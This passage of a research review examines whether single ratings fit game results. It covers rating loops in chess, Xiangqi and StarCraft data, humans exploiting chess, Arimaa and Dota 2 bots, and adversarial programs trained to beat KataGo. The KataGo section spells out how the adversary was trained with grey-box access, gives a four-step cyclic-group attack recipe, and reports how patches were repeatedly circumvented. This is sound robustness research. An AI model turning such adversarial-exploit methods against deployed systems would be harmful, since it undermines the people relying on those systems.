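*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the website PlayOK. Again the largest clusters were at middling ratings, and loops were most common among bands that won 40% to 60% of the time. Chance is a bigger problem here because the sample is much smaller. With fifty bands, for example, there would be 1,225 pairings, with an average of about eight games each.

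Li and colleagues also found a loop among three versions of one Xiangqi program, saved at different points while it learned by playing against itself. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games per pair, the 54% could easily be an even match. But the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.18, which is about three standard errors from zero, so a single rating per version probably fails here. (If the trio was the most striking of many, the evidence is weaker.)

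### Elite chess and StarCraft

Bertrand and colleagues analysed individual players instead of bands. Their chess data, from Lichess, covered more than 4.7 million games by over 40,000 players between August 2019 and May 2020. Each game was between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200. Their StarCraft II data covered 1.7 million tournament games among 20,000 players. They fitted a single disc from their disc decomposition to each dataset. A fitted disc is either transitive or cyclic.

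The disc was fully transitive among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. This matches what players of the two games believe, and the chess result supports the claim that the spinning top is narrow at its upper end.

A single disc captures only the main pattern in the results, though, so it can miss smaller loops. Players who meet 80 times are also an unusual group. In StarCraft, each player controls one of three armies with different abilities. Bertrand and colleagues combined the results for all three, which could hide a player's trouble with a particular army.

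Tang and colleagues point out that testing for loops directly is difficult when most pairs have never played, and a larger data set doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Their Go data covered 426,000 players with about 60 games each, so an average player had met at most 0.014% of the others. For the pairs that did play, single-number systems predicted the next result better than a multidimensional system in six of their eight data sets, including chess, Go and StarCraft.

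### Different opponents, different ratings

DeepMind's search-free chess program has two very different ratings. The program, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), is a neural network trained to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, on positions from 10 million games. It scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without working through possible replies. In fast games on Lichess, it earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans, and a rating of 2299 over 228 games in which nearly all its opponents were bots.

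The gap is 596 points. Between two players in the same pool, a gap of that size would mean an expected score of 97% for the stronger one. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Humans tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but bots play on. The network gave many winning moves the same top score, so it sometimes wandered between plans and let a won game slip. Ruoss and colleagues reduced this problem by letting Stockfish choose when the five best moves all looked almost certain to win.
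- Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots. The two groups are almost separate pools, and their ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, according to a chess master who looked at some of its games. Bots may punish these more severely than humans do.

If the two scales have drifted apart because too few games connect the pools, the network could be equally good against bots and humans, and the gap would not be evidence of non-transitivity. If bots punish mistakes that humans miss, the network's strength really does depend on which group it plays. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to have the same bots play many games against the same humans. If bots rated about 2300 also performed like 2895-rated players against humans, the difference in scales would explain the whole gap.

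A more recent chess study avoids this problem because its programs played one another directly. *CHSM8* (2026) first rated each program by its score against one opponent, a version of Stockfish set to a rating of 2000. On that scale, a model called CHSM8-Player-Base had 1890 points, ChessLFM with search had 2001 and Otter had 2021. These ratings imply that Player-Base should score about 35% against ChessLFM and 32% against Otter, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%.

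Player-Base beat Otter, Otter narrowly beat the weakened Stockfish, and Stockfish beat Player-Base, so the results form a loop. This is probably partly because Stockfish was the yardstick. At this setting, it plays strong moves mixed with deliberate mistakes, so a program's score depends on how well it copes with that unusual mixture. *CHSM8* then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 72 pairings among 20 players, and the five strongest kept their earlier order. One number per program was enough to identify the best ones, but it gave the wrong favourite in two matches lower down the ranking.

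### What ordinary play leaves untested

Nearly all the people in these records were trying to do well against whoever they met. Few of them had a reason to spend months preparing for one opponent, and a human opponent would have changed in the meantime. But a weakness that somebody finds in a fixed program today will still be there next month.

The records also contain few games in which a weak player could surprise a strong one. Bertrand and colleagues note that low-ranked and high-ranked players rarely meet on Lichess, and their elite data exclude anyone rated below 2200. In the studies that used rating bands, pairings between very weak and very strong players are among the most likely to have no games. Filling those gaps with Elo's predictions assumes that the stronger side wins.

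One missing player can make a game look like a perfect ranking when it isn't. Suppose a champion beats A, B and C, A beats B and C, and B beats C. Nash clustering puts each of the four players in their own cluster, which is a perfect ranking. Now add a specialist who loses to A, B and C but has learned how to beat the champion. The champion, A and the specialist form a loop, so they become the top cluster, and B and C each form their own cluster below it. The clusters were all the same size before, and now the top one is the largest, which no analysis of the original four players' games could have revealed.

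Results seem to fit a single ranking less well when researchers have deliberately trained such opponents. AlphaStar's training included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues report that non-transitivity began to appear in the StarCraft data once these agents joined the population.

In a second case, Li and colleagues' final Xiangqi program, JiangJun, won 99.41% of its games against people on the messaging app WeChat. An opponent they trained to beat it won 8.41% of the time, and an opponent trained in the same way to beat a program that had learned by ordinary self-play won 25.53%. These opponents may have been strong players in general, so their wins don't prove that a player who is weak overall could succeed by specializing. But they show that a nearly perfect record against the public can considerably understate how often a program loses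 to an opponent who prepares for it.

Ruoss and colleagues made their network vary its first five moves on Lichess so that opponents could not win by repeating a simple trick. They accept that someone who played it many times might still find weaknesses, and its 174 games against humans gave people little opportunity to do so. The attacks on KataGo are a much harder test of whether the spinning top really narrows at the highest levels of skill.

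## Human players who specialised in beating machines

People have been preparing for particular machines since the 1980s, and chess has the longest record of their results. Many of these players also had general skill ratings, which helps show whether a high rating was necessary, helpful or irrelevant for beating the machine.

### Closed positions and limited search

From 1986 to 1997 the Dutch insurance company Aegon sponsored a tournament in which people played only against programs. In the early years people hardly needed a special method. Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1989* lists people in 14 of the first 15 places, ahead of HiTech, one of the strongest research machines of its day. In 1993 David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951, and the English grandmaster John Nunn each scored 5½ out of 6, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1993*. But at a later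 Aegon event, 48 programs "soundly trounced" a similar number of people, according to The Independent's *Etcetera* column, which named both men among the losers.

Programs of that period had a weakness that a player could plan for. They examined moves and replies up to a certain depth, then scored the resulting positions with a formula. In 1997 Fritz, one of the best, examined more than 200,000 positions per second, or about 36 million in three minutes. A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, so 36 million positions cover every sequence only to a depth of about five half-moves (single moves by one side). Skipping lines that cannot affect the choice at best doubles that depth, to about five moves by each player. A plan that takes fifteen moves is well beyond this limit.

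In an open position, most dangers arise within a few moves, and a program missed almost none of them. In a closed position, where the pawns block one another, little that happens within the program's search limit changes its evaluation of the position. The program would move its pieces back and forth while its opponent slowly prepared an attack, and by the time its search detected the danger, it was often too late.

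The Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel was the outstanding specialist. *AEGON 1997 breakdown of opponents from their webpage* (Lonnie, 1997) reproduces the organisers' notes on the players, which give him 6 out of 6 in 1991 and 5½ out of 6 in both 1995 and 1996. His 11 points from 12 games in 1995 and 1996 correspond to playing about 417 rating points above his opponents' average. If the programs averaged 2300, he was playing at about 2720. For comparison, Friso Nijboer, then fifth in the Netherlands, was rated 2555, and van der Wiel was somewhere in the Dutch top ten. The gap is large, although it is based on only twelve games. Van der Wiel said of beating computers, "You can't do it just with normal chess," and attributed his success to being better at other games, especially bridge.

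Van der Wiel used this method against the program Hiarcs in the game that decided the 1995 tournament. Hiarcs scored 5 out of 6 that year, with a performance rating of 2632. Van der Wiel chose the French Defence, and by the fourth move the central pawns had locked together. The Independent's *Chess* column printed the game with the advice to keep the position closed, manoeuvre patiently and avoid tactics. Zsofia Polgar beat Mephisto Genius, another leading program, from a similarly quiet opening. Sharp openings could also work. Bronstein, who won the tournament in 1992 and 1993, beat programs with the Evans Gambit and King's Gambit, two old openings that most experts had thought hopeless against a computer.

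General skill clearly helped. Every grandmaster whose 1996 result appears in the organisers' notes scored at least 4 out of 6, while two international masters, one rank lower, scored 3½ and 2½, the lower score going to Paul Boersma, who was rated 2374. The organisers may have invited back mainly the grandmasters who had done well. Knowledge of computers and talent for other games did not make up for weaker chess. Alex Kure, a computer-chess expert rated about 2200, scored 1½ in 1997 and was pleased with the result. Jannes van der Wal, a former world champion at draughts, lost to a version of HiTech in 1993. Among grandmasters, though, the order did not simply follow chess strength. Van der Wiel finished above Jonathan Speelman, who had spent years in the world's top 25, and a point and a half above Yona Kosashvili, who was rated 2570.

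The method gradually became less effective. With good pruning, each extra half-move of depth takes about six times as much computing, so faster hardware increased search depth only slowly. Programmers also improved the formulas that scored quiet positions. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion, won two games against Deep Fritz by playing for long-term advantages, but lost two others and tied the match 4–4. Four years later he lost 4–2 to a newer version. By the time the grandmaster Andrew Tang played an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, a few draws were an achievement. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang scored 4 points out of 44.

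### Chess against an engine that is missing a piece

The best engines now win almost every game against people on equal terms, so ordinary matches do not show which people are better at beating them. Players' scores differ again in matches at odds, where the engine starts without one of its pieces.

Closed positions still worked in the earlier odds matches. The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes a last game in which both sides set up the same wall of pawns, which removed the tactics Komodo needed to have a chance.

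Leela's developers then trained a network specially for playing a piece down. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives results for two grandmasters with almost identical ratings who played at knight odds, one before the new network was introduced and one after. David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two in March 2024. Awonder Liang won one, lost six and drew seven that December. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Aleksandr Lenderman did even worse against the new network, with two wins, two draws and 14 losses. Liang did worse than Navara despite their similar ratings because the network had changed.

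The new bot itself specialises in playing against humans. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on home computers, found that deeper search made them worse. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that a deep search rates every move as hopeless and picks whichever would survive longest against a perfect opponent. A shallower search keeps moves that a person is likely to answer badly. Leela also often aims for closed positions, which used to help people hold off computers but now help Leela, because people can't see how to win them without giving material back.

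Even the strongest players lose heavily at knight odds in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura was second in the world in classical chess in early 2025 and, in Kaufman's view, the best player at one-minute games. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman reports that Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds that year, lost 9½–4½ at rook odds and drew the match at queen odds. Fabiano Caruana, a former challenger for the world title, scored half a point in nine games at knight odds. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, the results can't show much about how much a high rating helps.

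Rook-odds games with more thinking time are more informative. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 classical games that 17 players at a Jerusalem club played in November 2025 against a Leela bot that started without a rook. The report gives totals for all the games and for the 17 games with titled players, so readers can work out the figures for the other 14 by subtraction. It also compares these games with blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

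| Opponents at rook odds | Average rating | Time for each player | Games | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 grandmasters | 2714 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 59 | 25% |
| Titled players in Jerusalem | about 2290 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 | 32% |
| Other players in Jerusalem | about 2020 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 14 | 25% |

In Jerusalem, the titled players were rated about 270 points higher than the untitled players but scored only seven percentage points more than the untitled players' 25%. Elo's formula predicts about 61% from that baseline, nearly twice what the titled players scored. The difference is less than two standard errors, so luck could account for much of it. Most of the players were also between 12 and 23, and improving juniors are often better than their ratings. Players who won in the first round moved on to a smaller handicap, which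 took some of the best performers out of the second set of rook-odds games.

The Leela Chess Zero project reports that its odds bots generally perform better against higher-rated opponents. Its explanation is that a bot far behind will allow a draw by repeating moves, which weaker players accept and stronger players refuse. In Jerusalem, though, titled players drew slightly more often than the others.

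Thinking time mattered far more than rating. Grandmasters with a few minutes each scored no better than untitled club players with an hour and a half, and the Leela Chess Zero project estimates the effect of the time control at about 600 rating points. A list of human results that mixed blitz and classical games would therefore be nearly useless for judging whether rating predicts success.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an offer of $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to finish ahead of a Leela bot over 30 consecutive games. The bot gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. More than 400 of the games used a time limit of three minutes plus one second per move.

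Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz, won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Felix Xie, an international master, came second. He lost 25–32 but did much better than grandmasters such as Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell. Two other international masters scored around 30% or a little more, and everyone else scored much lower. The bot performed at a FIDE blitz rating of 2582, yet every higher-rated player except Xiong scored below 50%. Xiong credited practice, especially the many one-minute games he had played against the queen-odds bots.

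Kaufman and Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, had argued a year earlier about whether ordinary chess skill would predict results at huge odds. Blass saw no reason to assume that the best ordinary player would also be the best at huge odds, and thought someone rated 2600 might outscore Magnus Carlsen at queen odds in one-minute games. Kaufman expected skill at fast chess to matter most and would have bet on Carlsen or Nakamura. The prize went to a very highly rated blitz player, which supports Kaufman's view, though Xie's second place supports Blass's. Xiong's lead over Xie, 59% against 44%, is only about 1.4 standard errors. A high rating was nearly a requirement for winning, but among highly rated players, ratings were only a rough guide to who would do well.

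One player appears to contradict this. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who has long promoted what he calls "antichess" against computers, had a Lichess rating of 2082 when he posted three blitz games at rook odds, all draws. He scored 50%, against Nakamura's 32% at the same odds. In each game, Restrepo built a wall of pawns and then moved one piece (a knight in the first game, his king in the other two) back and forth until the position repeated. In two of the games, neither side captured anything. But these were casual games that he chose to post, he had White in all of them, and the bot is known to allow repetitions when it is far behind. A draw is a modest result with an extra rook. The old closed method let a much lower-rated player avoid losing, but these games don't show how he could win with it.

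### Hostages in Arimaa

Omar Syed designed the board game Arimaa in the early 2000s to be easy for people and hard for computers. Each side has an elephant, a camel and 14 weaker pieces. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker enemy pieces, and a piece on one of four trap squares is removed unless a friendly piece stands next to it. David Fotland's program Bomb challenged human players in the first five annual matches, from 2004 to 2008, and lost all of them.

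A player could beat Bomb by taking its camel hostage. The player's elephant held the camel next to a trap, and Bomb's elephant had to stay nearby to keep the camel from being captured. That left the player's own camel as the strongest free piece. The hostage won nothing immediately, but the advantage grew over many turns. Programs could look only a few turns ahead, because a turn consists of up to four steps and a typical position has thousands of possible turns. The delay put Bomb at a disadvantage, as closed positions had done to chess programs.

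Arimaa also shows how specialising can distort ratings. Players on the game's website could play the same bots repeatedly in rated games, which they called bot-bashing. Under Elo's formula, someone who beats a particular bot 95% of the time and plays nobody else will eventually be rated about 510 points above it, regardless of how well they would play against people. Such a rating would predict success against the bot well, but only because it was calculated from that success. This makes it hard to tell how much general skill the hostage method required. Sharp, a program by David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, finally won the challenge in 2015.

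### OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. In 2017 OpenAI built a bot for a one-on-one version. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the strong players who tested the bot in August and their matchmaking ratings, the game's equivalent of Elo. 58% of Dota players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

| Player | Rating | Bot version | Games won–lost |
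|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 6,200 | 7 August | 0–3 |
| Pajkatt | 8,500 | 7 August | 1–2 |
| CC&C | 8,900 | 7 August | 0–3 |
| Arteezy | 10,000 | 9 August | 0–10 |
| Sumail | 8,300 | 9 August | 2–1 |
| Sumail | 8,300 | 10 August | 0–6 |
| Dendi | 7,300 | 11 August | 0–2 |

The highest-rated player lost all ten games to the 9 August version of OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot, while Sumail, rated 1,700 points lower, beat it 2–1. If both players had the same chance of winning each game, a split this favourable to Sumail would happen about 4% of the time. But matchmaking ratings come mostly from the team game, and OpenAI describes Sumail as the top one-on-one player, so a rating based on one-on-one play would have correctly predicted who did better. Sumail's advantage disappeared against the next day's version.

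Pajkatt's only win came from buying an early magic wand, an unusual purchase that had never appeared in the bot's training. OpenAI added the item to the training and had a stronger version within days. At a public event, people played over 1,000 games, trying anything they liked, and found three kinds of exploit. In the first, players led a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. In the second, they used two cheap items to gain speed and get an early kill. The third required landing several difficult attacks in a row, and OpenAI credits it to players rated 6,000 to 7,000. It is the only one of the three for which OpenAI stresses that the player needed a lot of skill.

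The later system, OpenAI Five, played the full team game with a limited choice of characters. It beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019, and OpenAI then opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) says the aim was to learn whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently exploit it. The bots did not learn during the event (WIN.gg, *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*), so a strategy that beat them once could work again.

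OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, or 99.4%. But Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. People won about 1% of the games that both sides finished. Twenty-nine of 3,193 teams won at least once, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten times.

That team had found a real weakness. If every team had the same 1% chance in each game, a team playing 45-minute games nonstop for three days could expect about one win, and its chance of ten would be roughly one in ten million. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team won its ten games by avoiding group fights, attacking along separate paths, and cutting off the soldiers that the bots needed to attack its base effectively. The players also used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, and bought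 items suited to destroying buildings.

Participants shared such discoveries on Reddit and Discord. While the event was running, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Vice's *We Will Win* that the winners exploited every weakness and never fought the bots on even terms. He wondered whether people would find tricks that even low-ranked teams could use.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* puts the average rating of the 115 players who beat the bot at 6,500, and 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. The first team to win, Alpha Red, was a professional team from Thailand. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said afterwards that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. A high rating was probably almost necessary to win, since avoiding fights with bots this strong for 45 minutes is itself hard.

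The winners' average doesn't show how well rating predicted success among the teams that entered, because GamesBeat gives no average for the losers. Strong players may have been more likely to enter or to keep trying. Rating would have been a poor predictor of who won if the losing teams averaged 6,000, but a good one if they averaged 3,500. The results show more clearly that being very good was not enough, since OG, the best team in the world, lost both its games, and most of the winning teams won only once.

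### The attempts nobody wrote down

People write articles about beating machines but rarely about failing to. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, a Dutch club player whose teammates mostly had ratings of 2200 or higher describes a win that came after a long series of losses. In early 2025 Kaufman counted two real losses for the knight-odds bot in nearly 1,700 games, one of them to a grandmaster who took almost forty games to beat it. A player with a 2% chance of winning each game has a 55% chance of winning at least once in forty games. A record of only the win would make that player look like a specialist.

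The Leela prize was open only to titled players with high blitz ratings, so it could not have revealed a weak player with an unusual gift for beating the bot. We know of Restrepo's draws because he posted them himself. The strongest players have also usually spent the most time on a game, so some of the advantage that seems to come from a high rating may come from practice or persistence.

Conditions also differed in ways that affected the results. Aegon was noisy, and people chatted with the programs' operators and smoked during play, which bothered some participants more than others. Hardware and software changed between matches. Organisers also invited some players for their knowledge of computers. In 1997, Aegon brought in Gennadi Timoshchenko, a grandmaster rated 2530 who had written articles about computer chess, specifically to expose the programs' weaknesses. It is hard to separate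 the effect of such players' ratings from the effect of their preparation. That would require giving players of widely different ratings the same instruction and the same number of attempts against an unchanging program, and none of these contests did so.

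## Experiments that found hidden weaknesses in Go programs

People who prepared against chess engines or Dota bots left few records of their failures, and their targets often changed between attempts. KataGo's developers publish every version of the program, so a researcher can attack the same version a million times. Wang and colleagues did this with an attacking program, so they could count its losses as well as its wins and test how well it played against other opponents.

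### Training an adversary

Programs like KataGo learn Go by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacker, which they call an adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have made it imitate KataGo.

KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will answer as KataGo would. The adversary's search instead ran KataGo's own network to get the reply whenever it was KataGo's turn. This requires grey-box access, which means that the attacker can run the network on any position but can't see the numbers inside it.

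The adversary started from random settings and would have lost every game to the full KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against early, weak versions first and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary was playing the strongest network of the time, they raised KataGo's number of visits from one, which means no search, to 131,072. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

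Wang and colleagues' first adversary learned to secure one corner and scatter stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules the scattered stones kept KataGo's territory from counting. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones as dead, but KataGo had trained under the same computer rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

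The researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and got a much more dangerous opponent, the cyclic adversary. In all these games, the adversary used 600 visits per move and played against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
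| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error runs from roughly 58% to 84%, but even 58% is a winning record.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,220 days of work on one V100 GPU, which is 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing on the first estimate, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary's network needed about a fiftieth as much computing per position as KataGo's. Letting the adversary search beyond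 600 visits did not help, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

### What happens on the board

A Go player captures a group of connected stones by filling its last liberty, the last empty point next to it. The cyclic attack makes KataGo misjudge whether one large group is in danger.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small block of stones that looked dead, and KataGo built around it. From move 74 the adversary slowly enclosed KataGo's surrounding stones, which by then formed a closed ring around the block. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, lost the whole ring and never recovered.

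David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation for why the attack works in the comments on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from one side and pass the sum along. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice, which makes the group look safer than it is. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method.

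Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. The best evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits a position to break the ring, even if the tactical situation stays the same.

More search helps, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move even at a billion. The adversary had learned to set deeper traps for stronger opponents. After KataGo's last chance, capturing the ring took an average of 6.4 moves in games at low search and 8.4 in games at ten million visits.

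### A loop from novice to superhuman

The cyclic adversary is bad at Go. A novice co-author beat it as both Black and White, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also put it on the Go server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at about 17 kyu. (Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a beginner down to 1, and dan ranks then rise from 1.) The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since it also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

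KataGo's superiority over professionals is inferred from its strength relative to ELF OpenGo, an older program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Even the original KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals and would beat a novice, and a novice beats the adversary.

No single rating per player can fit this, because the adversary would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the novice and the novice above the adversary. Suppose the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, KataGo beats the novice 99.9% of the time and the novice beats the adversary 90% of the time. Only the first figure was measured. Elo ratings require the log-odds around the loop to sum to zero, but these sum to 12.6. If all three play each other equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings put them within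 40 points of one another and give KataGo a 54% chance against the novice.

The adversary's rating would be misleading even if it were based on only one set of opponents. It would be about 620 points stronger than KataGo at 4,096 visits, which no human can match, if only their games against each other counted, but a beginner if only its games on KGS counted.

The target's strength was also a poor predictor of its vulnerability. The passing trick eventually won almost every game against KataGo's newest network but only about 22% against an older, weaker one. The cyclic adversary also did worse against a very early network as the adversary trained longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to protect it. When Tseng and colleagues trained two new Go networks from scratch, both became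 more vulnerable to the cyclic adversary as they got stronger.

### Who found the flaw

Some people already knew about the flaw when a program discovered it. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, started by RobertJasiek, Wu recalls that people first noticed the weakness with cyclic groups in about 2020 or 2021. Wu tested other engines at the time, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and they misjudged the same positions.

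Beating a program takes much more than knowing that it misjudges some rare positions. The adversary learned to reach such a position from an empty board, against an opponent free to play anywhere. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted attacks, such as playing random moves along the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, but none worked well once KataGo had even four visits per move.

Skill at Go may not have helped the search for the flaw. Tseng and colleagues once started an adversary from KataGo's own network, so it began with superhuman skill. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had clearly improved. This is the most direct comparison available between a strong and a weak starting point, and the weak one did better, although this was one run and longer training might have changed the result.

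The starting point also affected which flaw an adversary found. Against the same patched KataGo, an adversary that started from random settings found the cyclic attack, while one that started from an early KataGo network found a flaw in the patch. The second adversary set up a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, and KataGo had to move because it was forbidden to pass. A team that wants to find a wide range of a system's weaknesses may therefore gain more from varied attackers than from one strong attacker.

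Recognising the danger took little general skill either. Wang and colleagues checked 250 games in which the first adversary tried its passing trick. KataGo won only 1.2% of them, yet after its final move it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Late in the same games, the adversary's small network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, close to the 98.8% of games it won. Although this network loses to amateurs, it evaluated these positions far more accurately than KataGo did because it had trained on them.

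### How much skill it takes to use the flaw

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine, who carried out the attack by hand, at about 6 dan amateur, roughly equal to an international master in chess. In Pelrine's one loss in the 15 games on KGS, the attack still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to FAR AI.

Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it three, five and nine free moves at the start. A professional with nine free moves would beat almost any human or machine. In other games, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each.

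The method takes only a few lines to describe:

1. Build a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn.
3. Fill the liberties of the program's ring, even if the race to capture looks lost.
4. Finish the capture before the program defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board to win.

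Each step takes ordinary Go skill. The player has to keep the small group alive, stop the ring from connecting to safety and judge how many points the capture must win. The post that gives the recipe says its readers probably can't carry it out.

A second-hand report in the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread suggests that players weaker than Pelrine can also succeed. One participant writes that a 5-kyu player on another server had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. That rank is about ten grades below Pelrine's, though ranks differ somewhat between servers. The report covers only one success and doesn't include the number of failed attempts or how much search KataGo used. The amount of search matters because KataGo without search is only about as strong as a weak professional.

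A middling club player can perhaps win with the method sometimes, but the only long run of wins by hand belongs to a very strong amateur. Wang and colleagues did not teach the method to players of different ranks and compare their results, which would have shown how much skill it requires. The adversary, which could consult the target's network before every move, won 97% of its games with a rank of about 17 kyu, so the minimum skill can be much lower still for an attacker with that access.

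General skill probably matters more when the target changes. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced Go player, says that the adversary had memorised specific sequences for setting up the ring. Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it to Leela Zero, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. (Nobody has published how often they failed.)

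### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo begin a small share of its self-play games in positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network playing at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

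Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later KataGo networks, along with two of their own. For one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against each new adversary and then training another adversary against the updated KataGo. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives these adversaries' win rates and their total training compute as a share of the target's.

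| Target | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
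| Vision transformer | cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already trained against. After Wu added positions from the gift attack and the December cyclic attack to the training, those attacks' win rates against the May 2024 network fell to 0% at 512 visits and 3% at 4,096. But each time, a new adversary found a variation that worked. To a human, the new rings are all the same trick and are easily answered by capturing the small group inside first, but KataGo's training did not generalise in that way. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

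In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then need to recapture one. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

The transformer result is evidence against Wu's explanation, or at least against convolution being the whole cause. The transformer played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals, yet it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The adversary's extra training alone used almost three quarters as much compute as the transformer's whole training. This proportion was high because the transformer had far less training than KataGo.

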